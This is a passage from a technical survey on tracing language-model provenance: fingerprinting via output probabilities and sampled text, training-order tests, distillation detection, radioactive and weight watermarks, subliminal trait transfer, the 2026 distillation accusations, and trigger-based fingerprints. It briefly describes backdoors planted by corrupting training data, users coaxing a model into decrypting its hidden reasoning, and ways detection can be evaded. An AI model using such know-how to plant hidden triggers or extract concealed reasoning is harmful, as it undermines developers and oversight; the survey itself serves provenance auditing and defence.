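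TokenPrint is more useful for drawing up a shortlist. For five R1 distillations, it ranked the true base first once and second four times, usually behind a close relative. It also works on the final output with only the top five tokens, with an AUC of 0.87 for recognising models from the same group. Temperature, the setting that makes sampling more or less random, doesn't change which tokens rank highest. Rounding the weights to 8 bits left an overlap of 0.92 with the original model, and rounding to 4 bits left 0.82 to 0.85. Chat services wrap each question in their own formatting, so an auditor has to apply the same formatting to the comparison models.

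### Signatures in output probabilities

A service that returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary exposes part of the model's last layer. The model computes its token scores, called logits, by multiplying its final activation vector $h$ by an output matrix $W$ with one row per token. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and $h$ has 4,096 entries (the model's width), each set of logits has 32,000 numbers but can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, which $W$ determines. Log-probabilities are logits minus a number that is the same for every token but changes from prompt to prompt, which adds at most one more direction. Someone who collects the full log-probabilities for somewhat more than 4,097 varied prompts can therefore work out the model's width and these directions.

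Suppose a model has three tokens and a single activation $h$, and the rows of $W$ are 1, 2 and 4. Its logits are $h$, $2h$ and $4h$, so for every prompt

$$\log p_3-\log p_2 = 2\,(\log p_2-\log p_1).$$

The factor of 2 identifies the output matrix and stays the same when the operator adds a system prompt, changes the temperature, or fine-tunes the model without changing $W$. Two developers who use the same data have no reason to arrive at exactly the same directions, so an exact match is better evidence of shared weights than similar answers are.

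Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested REEF alongside a method that uses only a model's outputs, which Yang and Wu had proposed in 2024. The output-based method gave scores of 0.9999 for lightly tuned descendants of Llama 2, 0.78 for CodeLlama and 0.64 for Llemma. Chinese-LLaMA-2, which has an enlarged vocabulary, scored 0.70 after far less retraining. The method separated FuseLLM's sources better than REEF did, with 0.9999 for Llama 2 and 0.01 for OpenLLaMA. It gave zero for models with reordered weights. Weights can be reordered without changing a model's outputs, but the reordering in this test must have changed them, because the method uses nothing else.

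This approach doesn't work on services that return only a few probabilities, but those may still be enough for a multiple-choice test. Zeng, Chen and Wu ask each model 971 questions with the answers A, B, C and D. They ask each question in its original form and in 13 slightly edited versions, with changes such as an extra space or brackets around the letters. Their method, BReF, records how each edit changes the log-probabilities of the four answers. For each pair of models, it picks the 25 questions where the edits change both models' log-probabilities the most and computes the cosine similarity between the two models' changes.

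BReF found the documented parent of all 22 test models, choosing from 19 candidates. But the score fell to 19 with 100 questions instead of 25, and to between 18 and 20 when the researchers rearranged the answer options. Rescaling the probabilities, as a change of temperature would, lowered the score by at most one. Sixteen of the 22 models were derived from their parents by quantization or instruction tuning, which change a model relatively little. The test takes 13,594 requests per model and needs the probabilities of all four answer options every time.

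### Fingerprints from text alone

If a service returns only text, an auditor can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models to name random things, such as a number, colour, animal or city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

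Bruckner compares two models' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model always answers 42 and another splits evenly between 42 and 37, the divergence is about 0.31. Averaged over 40 combinations of question and language, the divergence was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models. With the threshold set to make both error rates equal, the method rejected 7.3% of true identity claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 questions, both rates rose to 10.6%.

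A 7.3% error rate is low enough to check whether a service runs the model it advertises, but too high to search for an unknown parent, because comparing a suspect with 164 other models would give about 12 false matches. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the right family only 59.5% of the time. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA built from Llama, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was as close to an open Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. He presents this as a statistical anomaly, not an accusation.

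How a model is served can affect its answers as much as which model it is. In Bruckner's tests, ten of 34 pairs of providers supposedly serving the same model differed in their answers about as much as some pairs of different models do. He used a temperature of 1 and his own system prompt asking for one-word answers. He didn't test a hidden system prompt from the operator, and he excluded models that always reason before answering.

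Other methods use prompts designed to tell models apart. According to Bruckner, LLMmap identifies 42 model versions from their replies to eight engineered questions. Finding a model's parent is a different task from identifying its version. When Zeng, Chen and Wu reran LLMmap on their 22 models, it ranked the parent first for only five. TRAP uses optimisation to find strange suffixes that make one particular model give a chosen answer. ProFLingo searches for prompts that lead a model and its descendants to an answer that unrelated models would rarely give.

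Optimised prompts can stop working after a model is fine-tuned, and they can also produce the target answers from independent models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, points to a case in ProFLingo's results. Mistral 7B v0.2 gave the target answer to 70% of the prompts optimised for v0.1, more than any fine-tuned copy of v0.1 did, although Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the two versions as independent. A provider can also recognise odd prompts and treat them differently. *Stemma* (2026) builds its prompts from the reference model's logits and needs only text from the suspect model, but it also assumes that the provider isn't filtering or altering the replies.

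### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for the order in which a model saw its data. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so a descendant should give higher probabilities to text that the reference model saw late in training than to text it saw earlier.

The auditor needs a list of training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the steps $t_1,\dots,t_n$ at which the reference model saw them. A random sample is enough. The auditor gets the suspect's log-probability for each example and computes the Spearman rank correlation

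$$\rho\big(\{\log \mu(x_i)\},\{t_i\}\big),$$

where $\mu(x_i)$ is the probability the suspect gives to $x_i$.

The test assumes that the reference model's developers shuffled the examples at random. If the suspect is independent of that shuffle, every order is equally likely, regardless of what the examples contain or what the suspect has learned from them. The correlation then averages zero, and the auditor uses the t-distribution to convert the observed correlation into a p-value, as in the matching test for hidden units. A hidden system prompt or an odd sampling setting can weaken a real correlation but cannot create a false one, because it is unrelated to the shuffle.

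The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a correlation of 0.01 and 100,000 examples, $t$ is about 3.2 and the p-value about 0.0008. With a million examples, $t$ is about 10 and the p-value about $10^{-23}$.

Some text is easy for any model to predict, which adds noise. The auditor can remove much of this noise by subtracting the log-probabilities of an independent model. In a test of Pythia 6.9B on 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without this step, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the independent model, and $8\times10^{-20}$ with a Pythia model trained separately on nearly the same data.

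Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six. Three of the six were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The paper's figures for the amount of text differ between the main text, which gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for most OLMo models, and an appendix, which gives 100,000 and 1 million sequences of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million and 64 million tokens. The test also showed that the model published as Pythia 2.8B "deduped" was mislabelled, since it matched the order of the other Pythia dataset with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

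A small p-value shows a connection with the training order, but models can share that order without sharing weights. Pythia's developers trained several sizes of model on data in the same order, so the test would link Pythia 1.4B with Pythia 12B even though neither was built from the other. An auditor therefore has to check whether anyone else trained on the data in the same order, just as an auditor comparing weights has to rule out a shared seed.

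If the provider hides probabilities, the auditor can give the suspect the start of each training example and check whether the next token it generates matches the real one. One sample per example gives a very rough estimate of the real token's probability, but a rough ranking is enough for the test. With 3 million 16-token openings, this gave a p-value of $1.6\times10^{-4}$ for OLMo 7B. Four samples per opening, or 12 million in total, gave $5.6\times10^{-7}$. The suspect was OLMo itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the text-only version works on a fine-tuned copy.

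Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens would typically give a p-value below 0.001. They put the cost at about $179, using OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The test would take 56 million requests, seven for each of 8 million short sequences, so a provider's rate limits could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

An auditor who can't query the model and has only text it wrote, such as the posts of a social media account, can try two tests. One counts phrases in the text that also appear in the reference model's training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. Even with 1.28 million tokens from an unmodified Pythia 6.9B, the median p-value was still 0.025. The other test repeats the last part of the reference model's training on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model predicts the text better than the retrained copies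 do. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B, the median p-value was about 0.001, though a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. These p-values are approximate. In experiments with tiny models, the method failed once the suspect had fine-tuning equal to 1% of the original training.

### Agreement compared with control models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need far fewer prompts and no training records. They give random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and count how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's. They conclude that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if it matches that model significantly more often than it matches every control.

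Suppose a suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 70% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 60%. The difference is about 4.7 standard errors, giving a p-value of roughly $10^{-6}$. The method compares each p-value with a threshold that gets stricter as controls are added. With ten controls, the strictest threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005.

Tests of this method covered two collections totalling more than 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the reported parents were correct, and the method found 80% to 90% of the true relations. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree reduced the number needed to about 500. With only four random controls, the share of reported parents that were correct fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the more varied one.

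Unlike the p-value in the training-order test, the p-value here measures whether the suspect resembles one model more than the controls, so a separately trained model can get a low p-value if it has the same training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this with Pythia 1.4B and its deduped version, which come from separate training runs on similar data. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, more than Pythia 1.4B agreed with one of its own fine-tuned copies (77.1%). Nikolić and colleagues' test gave a p-value of about $10^{-5}$ for the unrelated pair. The training-order test gave 0.15 when it compared Pythia 1.4B with the deduped model's data order.

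Using more prompts doesn't solve this problem. In Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, precision fell as the number of prompts rose, because the test began to detect weaker similarities unrelated to descent. Adding a same-data model to the controls would prevent the false match but could also hide a true descendant. The method assumes that the auditor can find the suspect's most likely next token, if necessary by repeated sampling, and that the developer isn't trying to avoid detection.

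### Choosing a method for a text-only chatbot

Suppose the developer of an open 7-billion-parameter model suspects that a company's customer-service chatbot is a fine-tuned copy. The chatbot returns only text, has a hidden system prompt and doesn't let users set the temperature. These restrictions rule out REEF, refusal vectors, output-layer signatures and BReF.

Bruckner's test is a sensible first check. It uses 16 combinations of question and language, each repeated 15 times, for a total of 240 questions. The developer should also ask the open model and several unrelated models the same questions, each under a range of plausible customer-service instructions. If those instructions change a model's answers as much as replacing the model does, the developer should ignore the result. The chatbot may also refuse to name random animals.

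The developer should use Nikolić and colleagues' test as the main one, with about 500 prompts chosen to separate the candidates. Repeating each prompt ten times would take about 5,000 requests and give a reasonable estimate of the most common first word. The developer should include models with similar training data as controls, and also test known fine-tuned copies of the open model under the same invented instructions. The scores of those copies show how much agreement to expect from a real descendant, which the published results can't show for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with a hidden prompt.

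The training-order test would give better protection against a false accusation, but only if the developer kept a record of the data order. Sending 3 million requests at one per second would take 35 days, and the text-only version may not work after fine-tuning. The test would be more practical if the company agreed to an audit that provided probabilities.

If the chatbot agrees with the open model clearly more than with every control, the developer has good reason to ask for a supervised comparison of the weights. If it doesn't, it could still be a copy, since the method misses 10% to 20% of descendants even without a hidden system prompt.

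## Models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), without needing the teacher's weights. In 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this in secret. Comparing weights can't settle such an accusation, so the evidence has to come from the records of the company that runs the teacher, the student's behaviour, or a statistical signal that the teacher's owner put into its text.

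### Why comparing weights finds nothing

Zhu and colleagues' permutation test will correctly find no link between a teacher and a student that started from its own random weights. Swapping two of the teacher's hidden units, say 5 and 80, changes none of its answers, so a student trained on those answers would come out exactly the same. The student's weights therefore contain no information about the order of the teacher's units, and the original order is no more likely to match them than a shuffled one, however much of the teacher's text the student was trained on.

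If the student's developer started from a trained model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen, a weight test can identify that model but not the teacher.

### Traffic records, names and style

A company that offers a model online can see what each account asks for. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the pattern it looks for. A single request for help with data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

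Such records are good evidence that somebody gathered the text, but they don't show that anyone trained a particular model on it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a large business customer or a benchmarking project can look much the same. The company also has to identify who is behind the accounts, which is difficult when the requests come through resellers. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Outsiders can't check the attribution unless the company releases its logs.

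Sometimes a student gives the teacher's name as its own. The blogger ignacyr (2026) reports in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude 15% of the time. This is weak evidence of distillation, because people post conversations with Claude on the web and a model could pick up the name there. A developer who did distil Claude could also delete the name before training. The figure would be more informative if compared with the rates for models whose developers nobody suspects of distilling Claude.

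Similar style has the same weakness, since the separately trained Pythia models closely resemble each other just because they were trained on the same data. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found it difficult in realistic conditions to detect that a model had trained on another model's ordinary text, but had much more success when the text was watermarked.

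### A watermark that passes into the student

Sander and colleagues call watermarked text radioactive because it leaves detectable traces in a model that trains on it. In the usual watermark, a hash function combines a secret key with the last few tokens to pick a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, for each new token. The teacher adds a small amount to the score of every green token before choosing the next token. If the green list holds half the vocabulary, about 50% of the tokens in ordinary text would be green, and the teacher's text contains noticeably more. A student that trains on this text learns a weaker form of the same bias toward green tokens.

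Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, set out a test for this. The owner gives the suspect model $n$ pieces of text, no two of which end in the same few tokens, and works out the green list for each. With access to the model's probabilities, the owner averages the probability it gives to green tokens. With text alone, the owner samples one next token for each piece and counts the green ones. Call the result $g$, and let $\gamma$ be the share of the vocabulary on each green list. A model that never encountered the watermark cannot know the key, so its expected score is $\gamma$, and

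$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

is a valid p-value whenever $g$ is above $\gamma$.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the suspect scores 0.51. The p-value is 0.14 with 10,000 sampled tokens and about 0.00005 with 50,000. The formula gives conservative p-values. With 10,000 tokens, 0.51 is two standard deviations above 0.5, so a normal approximation would give a p-value of about 0.02.

Like the test based on training order, this one relies on randomness that the owner controls, so two models that learned from the same websites won't produce a false match. But the test texts must not depend on the key. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains how the test can otherwise flag a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs. If the owner feeds that model watermarked text, it may repeat a green phrase from a few lines earlier. A similar problem occurs when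 the watermark is made by selecting passages that happen to be green instead of by adjusting each token, because a model that writes like the teacher will tend to predict the same green tokens even if it wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs.

The ordinary watermark also damages the text. It adds the same amount to every green token, including those that make no sense in context, and a signal strong enough for a student to learn can make the teacher much worse. Xu and colleagues' method, which is a watermark despite its name, chooses the adjustments with the help of a small stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives token $t$ the probability $q_t$, and $S$ is the green list, the teacher adds a multiple of

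$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb 1[t\in S]-L), \qquad L=\sum_{t\in S} q_t,$$

to the token's score. The symbol $\mathbb 1[t\in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other.

For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last two are green, then $L$ is 0.4 and the adjustments are −0.24, 0.18 and 0.06. The more likely green token gets three times the boost of the less likely one. If the stand-in assigns a probability of 1 to one token, as it might for the last digit of a sum, all the adjustments are zero and the teacher's output is unaffected.

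The formula is the rate at which $L$ rises as the score of token $t$ rises. Xu and colleagues use it to estimate how much training on that token would increase the student's preference for green tokens. The estimate assumes that all directions of change in the scores are equally easy to learn, which they prove only for a model in which just the last layer is trained.

Their main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 3B as the stand-in. The teacher answered 7,473 school math problems, with the previous two tokens determining which half of the vocabulary was on the green list. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune either Qwen2.5 3B or Llama 3.2 3B on the answers. In one example at equal teacher accuracy, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark gave 0.09. The new method also did better on conversations and programming problems, and when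 the student was a Llama model that the Qwen stand-in didn't resemble.

A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for a public accusation, although an owner could lower it by testing on more text. Strengthening the watermark makes the teacher less accurate. At the strengths Xu and colleagues chose for one comparison, the teacher got 52% of the problems right with their method and 47% with the ordinary watermark. Xu and colleagues expect companies to watermark only the answers sent to accounts they suspect, so a student would probably train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. The signal weakened as the marked share fell, and neither method worked well with very little marked text. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) adds that detection also depends on the student's size and how its developer fine-tunes it. Success with a 3-billion-parameter student fine-tuned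 only on the teacher's answers therefore probably overstates how well detection would work on a large commercial model.

A positive result would show that the student learned from text written with the key. The student's developer might have collected that text through thousands of false accounts, or found it on a website where a paying customer had posted it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

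A student can also pick up a teacher's habits from seemingly unrelated text, an effect Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, the researchers instruct a teacher to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers like 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names cats. Cloud and colleagues saw this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5 7B. Another team found it in a small Gemma model.

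The trait passed mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher have moved from there by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the rates at which the outputs change with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The dot product of this movement with $\Delta$ is

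$$\eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. A student with a different base has different rates of change, so its movement need not be related to $\Delta$.

This makes subliminal traits a poor tool for tracing distillation between rival companies, which usually have different base models. A green-list watermark can pass between different base models because its signal is in the choice of words, and Llama learned one from a Qwen-based teacher. An inherited trait is more useful as a hint that two models share a base, which a weight comparison can confirm if the weights are available. Inherited traits also matter when tracing faults, because a developer who generates training data with a faulty model may pass the fault to a new model with the same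 base, and reading the data may not reveal it.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a low-rank method of fine-tuning. If that is right, the calculation omits an important factor, LoRA, and students whose developers train all the weights may be much less susceptible.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, under 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and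 matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

The MiniMax case comes closest to connecting the traffic with a particular model. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model being trained, and that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half the traffic switched to it within 24 hours, which would be odd for ordinary customers spread over many accounts. But Anthropic published totals and descriptions, not the records, so readers have to trust its identification.

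Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between ways of reaching American models and avoid detection. The quoted passages of his post contain nothing that an outsider could test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not confirm the distillation.

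On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory with more detail. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's post, and listed the American models each had targeted. SecureWorld reports that it accused Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The advisory is only partly independent of the earlier accusation, because it cites industry disclosures about networks of false accounts and repeats the detail about MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

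OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes how users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, about four each, which would have looked harmless in any single account. When it stopped the operation on 28 July, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was already out when the traffic peaked, so most of this text could only have helped train a later model.

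On 28 October The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, to train new models. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), which carries a Reuters story about the report, identifies the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) adds that the companies turned to Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. DeepSeek launched its upgrade on 17 October, about six weeks after Astra came out. If the report is right, a launch so soon after Astra's release suggests that DeepSeek probably used Astra's text in late fine-tuning and not in the original training.

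None of these accusations came with a published watermark test. Such a test would be easier on an open-weight student like Kimi K3, because anyone with enough hardware can compute its probabilities, but the teacher's owner would have had to watermark the teacher's outputs before the student was trained on them.

### Replies from China and the argument about ordinary practice

None of the six accused companies answered requests for comment on the September advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A day after The Information's report, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not commented on the Astra story, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

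The Chinese government has replied instead. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, since a company can distil its own models or use open ones, but widespread distillation is not evidence for the denial.

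The ministry's point that the practice is common has good support. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, argues that labs in both countries do it. For example, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). In purely technical terms, Moonshot allegedly did the same thing when it trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs.

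Anthropic and Kratsios both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to doing it covertly and on a huge scale, and Anthropic also objects to breaches of its terms of service. Even a perfect test of whether a student model had learned from Claude would not show whether anyone had used false accounts or broken those terms, because the evidence for that is in company records, not in the model.

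## Planting a watermark before release

Planting a watermark before release can help a developer in two common situations where the traces a model already contains are weak evidence. If the suspect model is available only as an online service, its answers may resemble those of the developer's model simply because both learned from similar text. And if one of several licensed copies leaks, comparing weights will show that the leaked model is the developer's but not which customer leaked it, because every customer received nearly the same weights.

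The owner can put the watermark in the model's weights or in its answers. Checking for a watermark in the weights requires the suspect model's files, but the error rate of the check is easy to calculate. A watermark in the answers can be checked through an online service, but whoever runs the service controls which questions reach the model and which answers leave it.

### A message in the weights

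Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a message into the weights of an image classifier while training it. The owner first chooses a message of $T$ bits, $b_1,\dots,b_T$, and a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers with $T$ rows. Each row has one entry for each of the $M$ weights that will carry the message. To read bit $j$, the owner computes

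$$s_j=\sum_{i=1}^{M}X_{ji}w_i$$

and records a 1 if the sum is at least zero and a 0 otherwise.

An ordinary network gives a random string of bits. To get the chosen message, Uchida and colleagues add a second term to the error that training reduces:

$$E=E_0+\lambda E_R,\qquad E_R=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big[b_j\log y_j+(1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\big],\qquad y_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_j}}.$$

$E_0$ is the network's error on its normal task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the message counts. The value $y_j$ is close to 1 when $s_j$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when it is large and negative, so $E_R$ is small only if every sum has the right sign with some room to spare. Differentiating gives

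$$\frac{\partial E_R}{\partial w_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{T}(y_j-b_j)X_{ji}.$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient. If bit $j$ should be 1 and $y_j$ is still low, the step adds a multiple of row $j$ to the weights, which raises $s_j$. This multiple shrinks as $y_j$ approaches the target.

With two weights, $w=(0.2, 0.3)$, and one row of the secret matrix, $(0.5, -1)$, the weighted sum is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the weights give a 0. If the owner wants a 1, then $y=0.45$ and the gradient is −0.55 times the row, or (−0.275, 0.55). A step of size 0.5 changes the weights to about (0.34, 0.03). The sum is now about 0.14, so the weights give a 1.

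Many settings of a large network's weights do its task about equally well, so the extra term only has to steer training towards one that also carries the message. Uchida and colleagues wrote a 256-bit message into one layer of a small classifier, and its error rate was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the message. When they instead changed the weights of a finished network, with no further training on its task, the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time all the bits were correct.

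The message was in 576 numbers, each an average over the layer's filters (the image-network counterpart of hidden units), so reordering the filters doesn't change them. Reordering the layer's inputs would, but an owner who kept the original weights could align the two models first, as AWM does.

Uchida and colleagues advise using fewer bits than there are weights to carry them. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) notes that longer messages are possible. Both points are reasonable, because random sign conditions on $M$ weights can usually all be met until there are about $2M$ of them, but a message near that limit leaves the network little freedom for its main task. The limit hardly matters for a language model, which has tens of millions of weights in a single matrix.

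### How likely a false match is

Suppose the owner plants 64 bits. If the entries of $X$ are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, then for any weights that have nothing to do with $X$, each sum is equally likely to be positive or negative. The rows are independent, so the chance that an unmarked model matches all 64 bits is

$$2^{-64}\approx 5.4\times10^{-20}.$$

This figure holds for any unmarked model because the randomness is in the owner's matrix, so the owner doesn't have to estimate the false positive rate from a collection of unrelated models, as AWM's developers did. But the owner must choose the matrix and the message before seeing the suspect model, since anyone can find a matrix that extracts a given message from a given model.

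A few bits may have changed in a real copy. If the owner accepts up to six errors, the number of acceptable strings is $1+64+2016+\dots+74{,}974{,}368$, or about 83 million, and the chance of a false match is still $4.5\times10^{-12}$.

In Uchida and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning changed none of the message's 256 bits, even when the new training images came from a different collection. Removing the smallest 65% of the layer's weights also caused no errors, and removing 80% caused two. Planting a second message in the same layer did the most damage. It flipped 30.9% of the first message's bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% in one with 2,304. Even 30.9%, or about 79 wrong bits, leaves strong evidence of the watermark. An unmarked model would get 128 bits wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so the probability of so few errors by chance is about $5\times10^{-10}$.

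These were small image classifiers, fine-tuned on far less data than the trillions of tokens that developers now use to retrain language models. The survival figures may therefore not hold for large models, though the false positive rate can be calculated the same way.

### Noise that shows up in the text

A provider applies a green-list watermark while the model chooses each token, so a customer who holds the weights can run the model without it. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) puts the signal in the weights instead. It adds a small random number, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, to each entry of one feed-forward matrix. Together these numbers form a secret vector $\xi$. The marked model then runs like any other, at the same speed.

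To test a text $y$ written in answer to a prompt $x$, the owner goes back to the unmarked weights $\theta$ and computes the gradient

$$g=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which measures how quickly the text would become more probable as each weight increased. The noise makes some texts slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, and the marked model tends to write the ones it favours. For those texts, $\xi$ and $g$ point slightly in the same direction. The test statistic is

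$$\psi=\frac{\xi\cdot g}{\sigma\lVert g\rVert}.$$

If the text is independent of $\xi$, then $\xi\cdot g$ is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, and the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. This means $\psi$ follows the standard normal distribution, whether a person or another model wrote the text. For example, if $\sigma=0.01$, $\xi=(0.02,-0.01)$ and $g=(3,-4)$, then $\xi\cdot g=0.1$ and $\lVert g\rVert=5$, so $\psi$ is 2 and the p-value is about 0.023. An owner with many texts can add up their gradients and compute one $\psi$ from the total, which is still independent of the noise if the model is unmarked.

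Block and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5 Mini. The p-values fell as the texts got longer, and testing 1,000 tokens took less than a second. Phi was the hardest to mark because it concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens, so the noise has less effect on which one it picks. On school maths problems, the marked Llama scored 61.1% and the original 63.0%, while Mistral and Phi scored slightly higher with the noise. GPT-4o picked the marked Llama's answers over the original's 45% of the time. Comparing the original with itself gave figures between 46% and 54%, so any loss of quality is small.

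The owner doesn't need to know the prompt, since altering or deleting it had little effect on the test beyond shortening the text. With Llama, the test still detected many texts after half of their tokens were randomly changed, and some after they were translated into French and back. Compared with a green-list watermark, GaussMark was harder to detect and less robust to edits, but did less damage to the writing.

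Block and colleagues designed the method to mark text, not to identify altered models, and they tested its robustness by changing the text. Light fine-tuning would leave most of the noise in the weights, but how much would still be detectable in the model's answers is an open question.

### Triggers

The other way to mark a model's answers is to plant triggers. These began as backdoors, which attackers create by corrupting a model's training data. According to *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025), Adi and colleagues were among the first to use this technique to prove ownership, in 2018. They worked with image classifiers, which can learn preset labels for a secret set of pictures.

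In Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, the owner fine-tunes a language model to give a fixed answer to trigger prompts. Each trigger contains a secret string, a request to decrypt it, and a hint that the message is a fingerprint. The training data also include the same request with random strings, paired with an apology, so that the model doesn't give the secret answer to every similar prompt. The version that needs only query access makes the model somewhat worse, according to *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026).

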